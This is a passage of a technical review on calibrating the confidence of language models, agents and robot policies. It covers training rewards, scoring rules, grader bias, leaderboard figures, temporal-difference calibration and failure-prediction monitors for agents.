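On Gemma-2-9B, the log-probability method had lower ECE, while the bootstrap had higher AUROC, and both differences are many times their standard errors. On Qwen3-8B, the bootstrap had lower ECE and the log-probability method had higher AUROC, though the AUROC difference could be due to chance. Asking the model directly for a number gave the highest ECE and the lowest AUROC on all four oracles tested, so the small advantage of stated confidence in the study by Michael and colleagues does not hold for every task.

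AUROC and expected calibration error (ECE) can also rank models differently. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their confidence on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.706 and the far smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct had 0.715, a difference that chance could easily produce with 100 problems. GPT-5's smoothed ECE, which avoids fixed bins, was 0.160, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct's was 0.632.

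Much of that second gap comes from the difference in accuracy, since GPT-5 solved 68% of the problems and the small model solved 29%. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, so the small model's average confidence is about 92%. A model that stated 92% confidence in every answer but solved 68% of the problems would have an ECE of only 0.24. ECE can therefore fall a long way when a model becomes more accurate, even if its stated confidence is no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

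### Training with right-or-wrong rewards

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, an Amazon study by Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, compared two ways of training the same models. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct answer in labeled examples. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, done here with GRPO, lets the model reason and answer, then gives a reward of 1 if a program finds the answer correct and 0 if not.

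They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 examples of each of two tasks, commonsense questions and deciding whether a prompt is safe. They tested each task on one familiar and one unfamiliar dataset, and took the probability of the final answer token as the confidence. Averaged over the three models and four datasets, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
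| None | 80.1% | 18.2 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.2% | 6.3 points |
| GRPO | 86.0% | 13.3 points |
| GRPO with a changed loss on the answer token | 86.3% | 8.5 points |

GRPO lowered ECE only because accuracy rose. Accuracy plus ECE was 98.3% before training and 99.3% after, so the models stayed almost certain of nearly every answer. Yaldiz and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the distribution of the confidences. The models were already overconfident before reinforcement learning.

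To find out why the high confidence persisted, researchers sampled 64 responses per question from the models before reinforcement learning. In 94.6% to 99.9% of the responses, depending on the model and task, the answer token had a probability above 0.99. Reinforcement learning strengthens responses that the model already produces, and almost none of these had lower confidence. A reward based only on correctness would not have favored such responses even if they had been more common.

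A second experiment replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning it had written for another question, which led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases and still assigned it a probability close to 1. The answer token's probability therefore measures how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, which is the problem Michael and colleagues had encountered.

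The two training methods are also harder to compare because the fine-tuned models answered directly, while the GRPO models reasoned first. Some of the fine-tuned models' advantage in calibration may come from answering without reasoning. A fairer comparison would include an untrained model that answers without reasoning.

The changed loss in the last row of the table pushes the answer token towards certainty after a right answer and towards equal probabilities for all options after a wrong one. This helps calibration, but the loss favours overconfidence. If an answer with two options has a chance p of being right, the loss is smallest at a confidence of p + (1 − p)/2, which is 80% for an answer that is right 60% of the time. At the accuracy of about 89% that these models reached on the familiar safety dataset, the ECE would be about 5.5 points, while the observed values were 7.1 to 8.7.

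### Reward models that favor high confidence

Chat models usually go through another kind of reinforcement learning, in which a *reward model* trained on human preferences scores each response. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether these scores depend on the confidence a response states. They made two copies of each response, then added a confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. For responses people had preferred, one widely used reward model scored the high-confidence version higher 2,884 times and the low-confidence version higher 89 times. For responses people had rejected, the counts were 2,598 and 374, so the reward model usually favored high confidence in those too.

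Training on such scores rewards high stated confidence, and the policies that Leng and colleagues examined stated high confidence more often after it. They also write that PPO training raised ECE, but their results are mixed. Across two models, two prompting styles and six datasets, ECE rose in 11 of 24 cases and fell in 13. Higher accuracy explains some of the falls. On GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, Llama3-8B's ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257 as its accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9%, so their sum changed little, from 98.5% to 99.6%.

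Leng and colleagues propose two remedies, PPO-M and PPO-C. PPO-M retrains the reward model to give higher scores to good responses when they state high confidence and to bad responses when they state low confidence. PPO-C removes the stated confidence before scoring each response. It then raises the reward for confidence if the response scores above a running average and lowers it otherwise.

PPO-M had a lower ECE than ordinary PPO in 23 of the 24 cases, but a higher AUROC in only 13. When Llama3-8B answered SciQ science questions directly, its ECE fell from 0.068 with PPO to 0.027 with PPO-M, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.651 to 0.612. PPO-M thus corrected the scale of the confidences fairly reliably, but made little difference to how well they separated right answers from wrong ones.

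### Rewards for accurate confidence

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, guessing earns 0.3 on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so training favors guessing. The reward also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence.

A *proper scoring rule* is a reward whose average is highest when the stated probability equals the true one. Wu and colleagues use

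Reward = 2cy − c²

where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This equals y − (c − y)², a reward for being right minus the squared error of the Brier score. If the true chance is p, the average reward is 2cp − c² = p² − (c − p)², which is highest at c = p. The maximum, p², grows with p, so the model still gains by solving more problems.

The table compares the average rewards for the question with a 30% chance. The middle column uses the PPO-C formula, assuming that the reward model scores right answers 1 and wrong ones 0 and that the running average is 0.5.

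| Stated confidence | Right-or-wrong reward | PPO-C reward | Scoring-rule reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.14 | −0.27 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.40 |

When an answer has a 30% chance of being correct, only the scoring rule makes 0.3 the best confidence to state. The PPO-C reward is linear in confidence, so the best choice is always 0 or 1. It is 0 for a 30% chance and 1 for a 70% chance.

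Wu and colleagues derive their rule from abstention. A user may want an answer only if its probability p of being right is at least t. A reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer makes answering better than abstaining exactly when p exceeds t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. They first tried to train a model directly on this reward, with t in the prompt and a different value for each example, but the model's abstention rate hardly depended on t. It abstained too often even when t was 0 and wrong answers carried no penalty.

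In the version that worked, the model states a confidence, and a program abstains whenever that confidence is below a threshold t. The scoring rule is the average of a rescaled form of the reward over all values of t. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems with this rule and tested the model on BeyondAIME.

| Training and source of confidence | Accuracy | Smoothed ECE | AUROC |
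|---|---|---|---|
| No further training, stated confidence | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, stated confidence | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 |
| Scoring-rule reward, stated confidence | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, critic's value at the last token | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.881 |

Accuracy plus expected calibration error (ECE) was 92% both before and after training with the right-or-wrong reward, which suggests that average confidence stayed the same while accuracy improved. In the Amazon study, accuracy also improved while confidence, measured by token probabilities, did not change. The scoring rule improved calibration and discrimination without reducing accuracy.

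The critic did well because its squared-error loss is a proper scoring rule, and because at the last token it only has to evaluate a finished answer. It was less useful earlier in a response. Wu and colleagues found that its value estimate fell when the response reached a contradiction, but not at the mistake that had caused it.

The same reward can train confidence in individual steps, even though only the final answer is graded. One version multiplies the step confidences. Ten steps at 80% each give 11% for the whole solution, which may be about right even though every step is overconfident. Another version uses the lowest step confidence, so the solution gets 11% only if one of its steps does. On BeyondAIME, the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect steps was 0.617 for the untrained model, 0.741 with the product and 0.788 with the minimum.

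The training carried over only partly to SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. The smoothed ECE fell from 0.821 to 0.459 and the AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.704, but the model still stated about 50% confidence on average while getting 6% of the questions right. Wu and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they say it proves that calibration is a skill independent of factual knowledge.

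### Agreement between the two signals

*Direct Confidence Alignment* trains a model to state a confidence equal to the probability of its answer token. For each training question, the method makes a copy of the model's response, replaces the stated confidence with the token probability, and trains the model to prefer the copy. These are the averages over four question sets:

| Model | Spearman correlation, before → after | Average difference in points, before → after |
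|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.34 → 0.42 | 9.9 → 5.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.19 → 0.13 | 23.0 → 48.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28 → 0.23 | 38.7 → 44.0 |

The method worked on one of three models. Even on that model, both signals were mostly between 90% and 100% before training, so the paper suggests the model may simply have learned to state high figures more consistently.

Gemma's results also show that the two signals can agree without either being accurate. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the trained model's signals differed by only 5 points on average, but it answered 61% correctly. If its confidence was still mostly above 90%, both signals were about 30 points too high. The paper calls token probability a reference signal, not a measure of truth, and notes that the method is most useful when token probability is the better calibrated of the two.

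The paper reports that all its Spearman correlations are significant at p < 0.01, including one of 0.06 for Mistral on TruthfulQA. The standard errors in the same table imply a sample of about 810 questions, and at that size a correlation of 0.06 has a p-value of about 0.09.

### Answer length and the grader

All these comparisons depend on correct grading. Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade, but the word-overlap scores that researchers often use for free-form answers can penalize length. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", only one of its six words matches. Its ROUGE-L F1, a common overlap score, is 0.29, which is below the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the grading program marks a correct answer wrong.

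Several uncertainty scores also depend on length. The probability of a whole answer shrinks with every token, so longer answers are scored as more uncertain. When the grader has the same length bias, the score appears to predict the model's errors, but those errors are actually the grader's.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Half of a model's answers are short and half are long, half of each kind are correct, and the uncertainty score is the answer's length. The score is unrelated to correctness, so its true AUROC is 0.5. Suppose the grader marks half of the correct long answers wrong and makes no other mistakes. Two thirds of the answers marked correct are then short, compared with 40% of those marked wrong, and the AUROC rises to 0.63. If the grader had made the same number of mistakes without regard to length, the AUROC would have stayed at 0.5.

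*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that any bias shared by the grader and the score distorts AUROC in this way, while independent grading errors only pull it towards 0.5. The paper also tests eight uncertainty methods with seven graders, four models and four datasets. Changing only the grader changed which methods ranked best. Answer length alone did about as well as real uncertainty methods under word-overlap graders, but ranked last when another language model graded the answers.

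To decide which graders to trust, Santilli and colleagues had four people label each of 450 answers. Language-model graders agreed best with the human labels, and the researchers recommend using them after checking them against human labels for each new task. But a language-model grader can also share biases with the confidence signal, especially if the same model produces both. For example, it might respond to an assured writing style that accompanies high stated confidence.

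### Figures for commercial models

The most extensive public figures come from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a leaderboard for a test of 2,500 expert-level questions. Each model gives an answer and a confidence, and another model checks the answer against the key. The leaderboard reports a root-mean-square calibration error. In December 2026, the top model was 54.8% accurate and had a calibration error of 39 points. Among the models that the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists as current in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an error of 46 points, GPT-5 Pro 49 and Kimi K2.5 67.

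Two models on the leaderboard have nearly the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but calibration errors of 20 and 51 points. If the second model had stated 100% confidence in every answer, its error would have been 54 points, so it can have expressed only very little doubt.

The organizers accepted an exact-answer question only if several leading models got it wrong, which inflates the calibration errors. Suppose a calibrated model gives 80% confidence to 1,000 answers, and 200 of them are wrong. On a test made only of those 200 questions, the model would have 80% confidence and zero accuracy. Newer models were not used to select the questions, but they probably share some of the older models' mistakes. Even if they did not, the hard-easy effect would make them look overconfident on such difficult questions.

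Errors in the answer key have a similar effect, because a model that confidently gives the right answer counts as overconfident when the key is wrong. According to the encyclopedia article, the research organization FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The Center for AI Safety, which helped create the test, released a cleaned-up version in September 2026. AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* reports that the center's Risk Index counts miscalibration on the test as one of six high-risk behaviors. Any inflation in the calibration errors can therefore carry over into that index.

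Companies' own reports sometimes describe abstention instead. Anthropic writes in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower, though within the margin of error. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, about half of the additional answers are right. In that case, a user who loses more from a wrong answer than she gains from a right one would be better off with Mythos 5.

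None of these figures can show why two models differ. Commercial models differ in size, training data, rewards and amount of reasoning, and their developers publish few of the details. The Amazon study could link a change in calibration to a change in training because it started from the same models and used the same examples, but the presence or absence of reasoning was still a confounding factor.

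## Uncertainty in agents and robots that act over many steps

An *agent* is a model that works towards a goal through a series of actions, such as searching for documents, editing files or moving a robot arm. Often nobody can tell whether it has succeeded until it stops. Its confidence can therefore refer to the current step or to the whole task, and Lin and colleagues define calibration separately for each:

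Step: Pr(step t succeeds | cₜ = p) = p

Task: Pr(task succeeds | Vₜ = p) = p, for every step number t separately

Here cₜ is the confidence in step t, and Vₜ is the estimated chance, after step t, that the whole task will succeed. Vₜ is a value estimate, like the output of a critic. Even if cₜ is calibrated, the estimate for the whole task may not be.

### Multiplying step confidences

When a task succeeds only if every step does, the confidence in each step is not enough to determine the probability that the task succeeds. Suppose an agent takes two steps, and the same coin toss decides both. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 is calibrated for each. If both steps succeed on heads, the task succeeds half the time. If the first step needs heads and the second needs tails, the task never succeeds. Multiplying the step confidences gives 0.25 in both cases.

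For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ·√[p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two steps each have a 90% chance of success, the chance that both succeed is 81% if they are independent and 85.5% if their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5. Multiplying the steps' chances gives the exact result when each factor is the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. This product doesn't give the task's chance of success if the agent can repair its mistakes, because the task can still succeed after a failed step.

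Lin and colleagues measured this dependence between steps in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent carries out chores. They counted a step as correct if it did not lengthen the remaining plan of a built-in expert. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model played 512 episodes of up to 50 steps. If steps were independent, the chance of no error in the first 20 would be the product of their success rates, 0.490, but the measured chance was 0.622. Some of this dependence arises because some games are easier than others. The correlation between a step's success and an error-free record up to that step was 0.079 across all games, but only 0.035 within a game.

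Dependence between steps can cause less error than overconfidence at each step. In another experiment, a model answered chains of four unrelated school mathematics problems and stated its confidence in each answer. The product of its confidences was far higher than the share of chains it got entirely right. Overconfidence in the single answers contributed 0.468 to the error, about ten times as much as dependence between them did.

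### Errors that cancel across steps

The task definition requires calibration at every step number because errors at different steps can cancel when all steps are pooled. Lin and colleagues saw this with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. The model could search or answer for up to six steps, and at each step it stated the probability that its final answer would be right. Over all 954 steps of 300 runs, the ECE was 0.125. The stated probability was on average 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth.

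The model's average stated probability hardly changed, from about 49% at the first step to 45% at the sixth, but the success rate of the runs that reached each step fell from 66% to 13%, because runs on easy questions had already ended. The model's estimates did not reflect that a long search was a bad sign. With a constant estimate of 50%, the gap between stated probability and success rate would have shifted by almost the same amount.

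Recalibrating the estimates on all steps together lowered the ECE to 0.028 but left the late errors almost unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same questions correctly (72% versus 66%), but its ECE was 0.248 and its estimates were too high at every step.

On ALFWorld, Lin and colleagues compared the stated probability with a baseline that uses only the number of steps taken so far. The figures pool all steps of all runs.

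| Estimate | Qwen3.5-9B: ECE | Qwen3.5-9B: AUROC | Llama-3.1-8B: ECE | Llama-3.1-8B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability of success | 0.209 | 0.533 | 0.650 | 0.293 |
| The same, recalibrated | 0.008 | 0.549 | below 0.001 | 0.498 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.193 | 0.732 | 0.093 | 0.662 |
| Number of steps taken | 0.021 | 0.755 | 0.009 | 0.768 |

Recalibration gave Llama's estimates a nearly perfect ECE by making them almost constant, so they no longer distinguished good runs from bad ones.

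Lin and colleagues conclude from the AUROC of 0.293 that a monitor would do better to ignore Llama's stated probability than to trust it, but much of that low figure may come from pooling early and late steps. Llama's stated probability rose from about 60% early in a run to more than 83% near the end, while the runs still going were increasingly likely to fail. Late steps therefore combined high confidence with failure, which lowers the pooled AUROC even if the model ranks runs sensibly at any given step. The step count predicts failure well across all steps but cannot separate two runs that have both reached step 20. A researcher who wants to know which runs are likely to fail at that point should compute the AUROC among only the runs that reached step 20.

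### Bellman calibration

A sequence of predictions can also be checked against itself. Exact values give TD errors that average zero at every state, a property known as the Bellman equation, and van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a calibration standard. An estimate V is *Bellman calibrated* if, for every value v that it takes,

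E[r + γV(s′) | V(s) = v] = v

where r is the next reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount for delay. States with the same predicted value may have different targets, but the average target must match the prediction.

Their method for correcting an existing estimator uses single steps from runs that played no part in training it.

1. For each recorded step, compute the target r + γV(s′) from the current predictions.
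2. Group the states by their original predicted value and average the targets in each group, or fit a curve that never decreases.
3. Replace each prediction with the average for its group.
4. Repeat with the new predictions. The error from stopping early shrinks by a factor of γ each time, so a few rounds are usually enough.

If another policy produced the data, the method gives more weight to the actions that the policy of interest would take more often.

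Bellman calibration is a weaker condition than agreement with final outcomes. Suppose the first state of a two-step task already determines the result, rewards are not discounted, and half of all runs succeed. An estimator gives 0.51 to first states that lead to success, 0.49 to those that lead to failure, and 0.5 to every second state. No prediction differs from its average target by more than 0.01, yet every first prediction differs from the final outcome by 0.49. The correction would make the estimator less useful by replacing both 0.51 and 0.49 with 0.5.

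Van der Laan and Kallus call agreement with final outcomes *strong* Bellman calibration. They consider it generally unattainable in their setting, where researchers have data only on single steps, often recorded under another policy. A researcher who can run the agent to the end can compare predictions with final outcomes directly. Bellman calibration is most useful when complete runs are hard to collect or unavailable.

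### Temporal-difference calibration

Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, use the next prediction to train an estimator rather than to correct one. They compute a Brier score at every step, which is lowest when the prediction equals the true value. An estimator can learn that value by training every prediction towards the final outcome. Temporal-difference training, which Xu and colleagues used for their value probe, instead moves each prediction towards the next one and only the last towards the outcome. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues take the next prediction from an older copy of the network that stays fixed during each update, which avoids the distortion in the loss of Xu's probe. This training may be less noisy than training on outcomes, because the next prediction can draw on many runs that passed through similar states,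 while the outcome reflects only one.

The researchers tested the method on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. These models assign probabilities to their actions, but the probabilities don't necessarily indicate how likely the robot is to succeed. For example, a robot moving with an empty gripper can open or close it at random without harm, so uncertainty about that action doesn't predict failure.

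One predictor was a recurrent network, which processes the model's hidden states in sequence. The table shows its results on tasks left out of its training, averaged over 21 random splits of the tasks. LIBERO is a simulator, and WidowX and Franka are real robot arms.

| Model and setting | Brier score, trained on outcomes | Brier score, temporal-difference | AUROC, trained on outcomes | AUROC, temporal-difference |
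|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| π₀-FAST, LIBERO | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| π₀-FAST, Franka | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| π₀, LIBERO | 0.172 | 0.097 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues made the same comparison with two other predictors, a simpler network that also used hidden states and a recurrent network that used only action probabilities. Across all three predictors, temporal-difference training gave a lower Brier score on unseen tasks in 15 of 17 comparisons but a higher AUROC in only 8. The simpler network's AUROC fell in all six settings. The method therefore seems to improve the scale of the predictions more reliably than their ranking.

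The Brier score of 0.215 on the Franka runs is only a little better than the 0.25 that always predicting 0.5 would give, since exactly half of those runs succeeded.

Run length may also help the predictors on LIBERO, where a run ends when the robot succeeds but a failed run continues until the time limit. The evaluation compares runs at the same fraction of their final length, so a failed run has lasted longer than a successful one at the halfway point, and a recurrent network could detect this. Run length can't help on WidowX, where every run lasts 50 steps. Temporal-difference training still cut the Brier score there from 0.344 to 0.192 for the predictor that used only action probabilities, which is the best evidence for the method.

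The predictor can also guide actions. In three unseen LIBERO tasks, a program sampled ten possible actions at each step, simulated each one and chose the one with the highest predicted value. OpenVLA succeeded in 55% of runs with the temporal-difference predictor and 50% with the one trained on outcomes, both higher than OpenVLA alone. But the program needs a simulator, and the predictor does not transfer to other robots. A predictor trained on LIBERO had an AUROC of 0.54 on WidowX.

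### Correlations over ten robot tasks

Other robot researchers have tested how well uncertainty scores rank whole tasks by averaging a score over many starting positions of each task and correlating the averages with the policy's success rates. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) did this for ten long LIBERO tasks in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*. Their score was the disagreement between two copies of a policy trained on the same data in different orders. The Spearman correlations, with signs reversed so that higher is better, were 0.71, 0.53 and 0.44 for three kinds of policy.

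Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, repeated the test on the same ten tasks in October 2026. Their own score needs only one policy and measures how far a new situation lies from the training demonstrations in the policy's hidden states. The table gives the average and standard deviation over three seeds, which are training runs with different random starts.

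| Score | Spearman correlation with success, higher is better |
|---|---|
| Distance from training demonstrations | 0.77 ± 0.08 |
| Disagreement between two policies | 0.75 ± 0.12 |
| Entropy of the language backbone | −0.09 ± 0.19 |
| Number of training demonstrations for the task | 0.82 ± 0.18 |

The backbone is the part of the policy that processes the images and the instruction. The entropy of its next-token distribution measures the uncertainty in its prediction.

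With ten tasks, a Spearman correlation must exceed about 0.65 to reach p = 0.05. A single correlation of 0.77 exceeds this threshold, but its 95% interval would run from roughly 0.25 to 0.95. The correlations of 0.53 and 0.44 would not reach the threshold if each came from a single test. Backbone entropy may still be useful, since a single correlation of −0.09 over ten tasks is compatible with a true correlation above 0.5.

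More seeds would not solve this, because every seed uses the same ten tasks. The ± 0.08 describes how much the result changes when the researchers retrain the policy, but not how much it would change with ten other tasks.

In the last row, counting the demonstrations for each task did at least as well as any uncertainty score, which suggests a simple explanation for the high correlations. At the start of the experiment, the policy had seen demonstrations for three of the ten tasks. It succeeded in 70% to 88% of attempts at those three and almost always failed at the other seven, so any score that separated the two groups would have had a high correlation.

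Keller and colleagues therefore also tested whether the scores could predict which starting positions within a task would lead to failure. After ten rounds of further training, the AUROC was 0.57 for the score that had reached 0.77, and 0.55 for the disagreement between policies. The best score on this test, another measure of distance from the demonstrations, reached 0.61. Chance limits how well any score can predict failure here, because 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated attempts from the same starting position. These scores can help decide which tasks need more demonstrations, but they are much less useful for deciding when a robot needs help with a familiar task.

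### Difficult tasks and failing runs

Programs that monitor coding agents have the same problem. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites an earlier method with an AUROC of 0.94 on customer-service tasks and 0.80 on coding tasks. It examines how much of such a result would remain if researchers compared only runs of the same model on the same task.

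In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) studied seven models that had each attempted the same 500 software problems once. They trained predictors on the text of unfinished runs. After 20 steps, the predictors had a pooled AUROC of about 0.62. A score based only on how many other models had failed at the problem reached 0.92.

The predictors had mostly learned to recognise difficult problems and weak models. More than 99% of the pairs used to compute the pooled AUROC compared attempts at different problems. When two models attempted the same problem, the predictors ranked the two attempts correctly about 60% of the time, while always picking the stronger model was correct 72% of the time. When the stronger model failed and the weaker one succeeded, the predictors ranked only 42% of pairs correctly.

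Adding the predictors' scores to problem difficulty and model identity barely changed the pooled AUROC. But the predictors were simple. Most used word frequencies, and the largest was a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. A probe on hidden states might detect more.

A retry helps only when the agent could have solved the problem, so a predictor that mainly flags difficult problems will flag the attempts where a retry is least likely to work. In a separate set of repeated runs by two older models, 42% of the variation in outcomes was between attempts by the same model at the same problem, which means many failures were worth retrying.

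### Predicting failure and preventing it

Deciding whether to intervene takes more than a calibrated estimate of the chance of failure. Lin and colleagues define the *intervention advantage* as the expected result of intervening now minus the expected result of letting the agent continue. Two runs with the same chance of failure can have very different intervention advantages. For example, an agent can close a file it opened by mistake but can't take back an email it sent to the wrong person.

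In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a program acts on accurate warnings. They trained a small language model as a critic to predict from each step whether a run would fail, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks. When the critic estimated the chance of failure at above 0.6, the program either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. They tested both interventions with and without recalibrating the critic.

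| Agent and tasks | Success without intervention | Success with intervention, four versions |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1, HotpotQA | 64.0% | 34.7% to 38.5% |
| GLM-4.7, HotpotQA | 70.3% | 66.7% to 70.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B, HotpotQA | 57.0% | 49.7% to 54.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1, ALFWorld | 16.1% | 15.3% to 16.6% |
| GLM-4.7, ALFWorld | 14.7% | 13.4% to 15.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B, ALFWorld | 5.8% | 6.9% to 8.6% |

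On HotpotQA, no version improved any agent, and even the best one lowered MiniMax's score by about 26 percentage points. On GAIA, a set of 30 harder assistant tasks, every version lowered every agent's average success.

An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed, but it can also ruin one that would have succeeded. If p is the failure rate without intervention, r the share of failures that it rescues and d the share of successes that it ruins, then

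Change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

Intervening raises the success rate only if p > d/(r + d), where p is the agent's failure rate, r is the share of failing attempts that the intervention rescues, and d is the share of successful attempts that it breaks. In a trial of 50 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervening would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, and the predicted gain was 4.5 percentage points. But the estimate of d rests on very few cases, because the agent solved only about five of the 50 tasks per run.

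The intervention caused about seven failures in MiniMax's runs for each one it prevented. If that ratio held on HotpotQA, a net loss of 26 tasks in 100 would mean about 30 failures caused and 4 prevented. At those rates, intervening would help only if MiniMax failed at more than about 80% of the tasks, but it failed at 36%.

Comparing one run with the intervention to one run without it can exaggerate both r and d. If an agent's results vary by chance, a second attempt would turn some successes into failures and some failures into successes even without an intervention. These chance reversals cancel on average in the overall success rate, so the loss of 26 points does not depend on them.

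The evidence for a benefit is much weaker than the evidence for harm. Qwen's largest gain on ALFWorld among the four versions was 2.8 points, with a p-value of 0.014. This misses the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125 for four tests, and counting the other two agents would lower the threshold further.

The AUROC of 0.94 may also overstate how well the critic detects a failing run. It comes from 1,372 steps on only 21 tasks, and all steps in a run share the same outcome. As with the coding agents, a critic could score highly by identifying difficult tasks.

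Better calibration did not prevent the harm. Recalibration cut the critic's ECE from 0.245 to 0.136 for Qwen and from 0.355 to 0.150 for GLM, but on HotpotQA it sometimes raised success slightly and sometimes lowered it. The harm was greatest for MiniMax, even though the critic's ECE before recalibration was lowest for that model, at 0.133. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect failure prediction would add at most 4 to 8 points with interventions of this kind, because the agents handle mid-run corrections badly.

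## Turning test results into a list of calibration faults

An *issue list* is a written record of the calibration faults found in one policy, with the evidence for each. It describes each fault specifically enough that a developer can fix it and test the fix. For example, a developer can't tell what to change from an ECE of 0.1 alone, but she can if she reads that the critic's estimates for algebra are 0.10 too high.

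Researchers have not agreed on a format for a list of calibration faults, or on which statistics it should contain. Lane counts 82 major calibration metrics. Parts of such a list already exist in the logs of training libraries, in medical statistics and in a diagnostic for agents that use tools.

### Explained variance in training logs

Training libraries commonly log *explained variance*, the measure that Kazemnejad and colleagues used to check their critic. Its general form uses the return G, the total reward that follows a state:

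EV = 1 − Var(G − V)/Var(G)

Explained variance is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for any constant prediction, and below 0 for worse predictions. Ray, a machine-learning library, sets any value below −1 to −1. Libraries differ in which metrics they log. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* lists the critic's loss among its metrics but not explained variance. In ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.trainer.verl.utils*, one function's description lists explained variance, but its code never computes it.

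Adding a constant a to every estimate leaves explained variance unchanged, because Var(G − V − a) = Var(G − V). The documentation for scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.explained_variance_score* warns about this and generally recommends R², which penalizes an offset. A critic that always predicts 0.9 scores 0 whatever the success rate, the same score that Stable-Baselines3's *Logger* describes as no better than predicting zero.

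For a calibrated critic, Cov(V, G) = Var(V), so Var(G − V) = Var(G) − Var(V). Explained variance is then Var(V)/Var(G), which equals r², the squared correlation. For any critic,

EV = r² − (r − sd(V)/sd(G))²

Explained variance is Murphy and Epstein's skill score without the penalty for an offset. If it is clearly below r², the range of the predictions is wrong. The Inflated estimator from the ten-problem example has an r² of 0.36 but an explained variance of 0.20.

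*Le Critique* points out that when λ is 1, G − V is the advantage, so explained variance is the share of the advantages' variance that the critic removes. *EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) relies on the critic when explained variance is positive and on the average reward of the batch otherwise. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the best validation success rate was 60% with this method, 31% with PPO and 16% with GRPO.

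A critic with negative explained variance can still rank states correctly. Suppose it gives 0.95 to states worth 0.6 and 0.05 to states worth 0.4. Its explained variance is −0.45, so Pan and colleagues' rule would discard it, although it ranks the states perfectly. Narrowing its estimates to 0.6 and 0.4 would raise the score to 0.04, the most that any critic could reach on these states.

The test result also depends on how the return is defined. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL* describes a log that compares the critic with returns from generalized advantage estimation, Gₜ = Aₜ + V(sₜ), and a sample configuration that sets λ to 0.95. With that setting, the returns consist largely of the critic's own later estimates, and the final reward has a weight of only 0.6% a hundred tokens before the end of a response.

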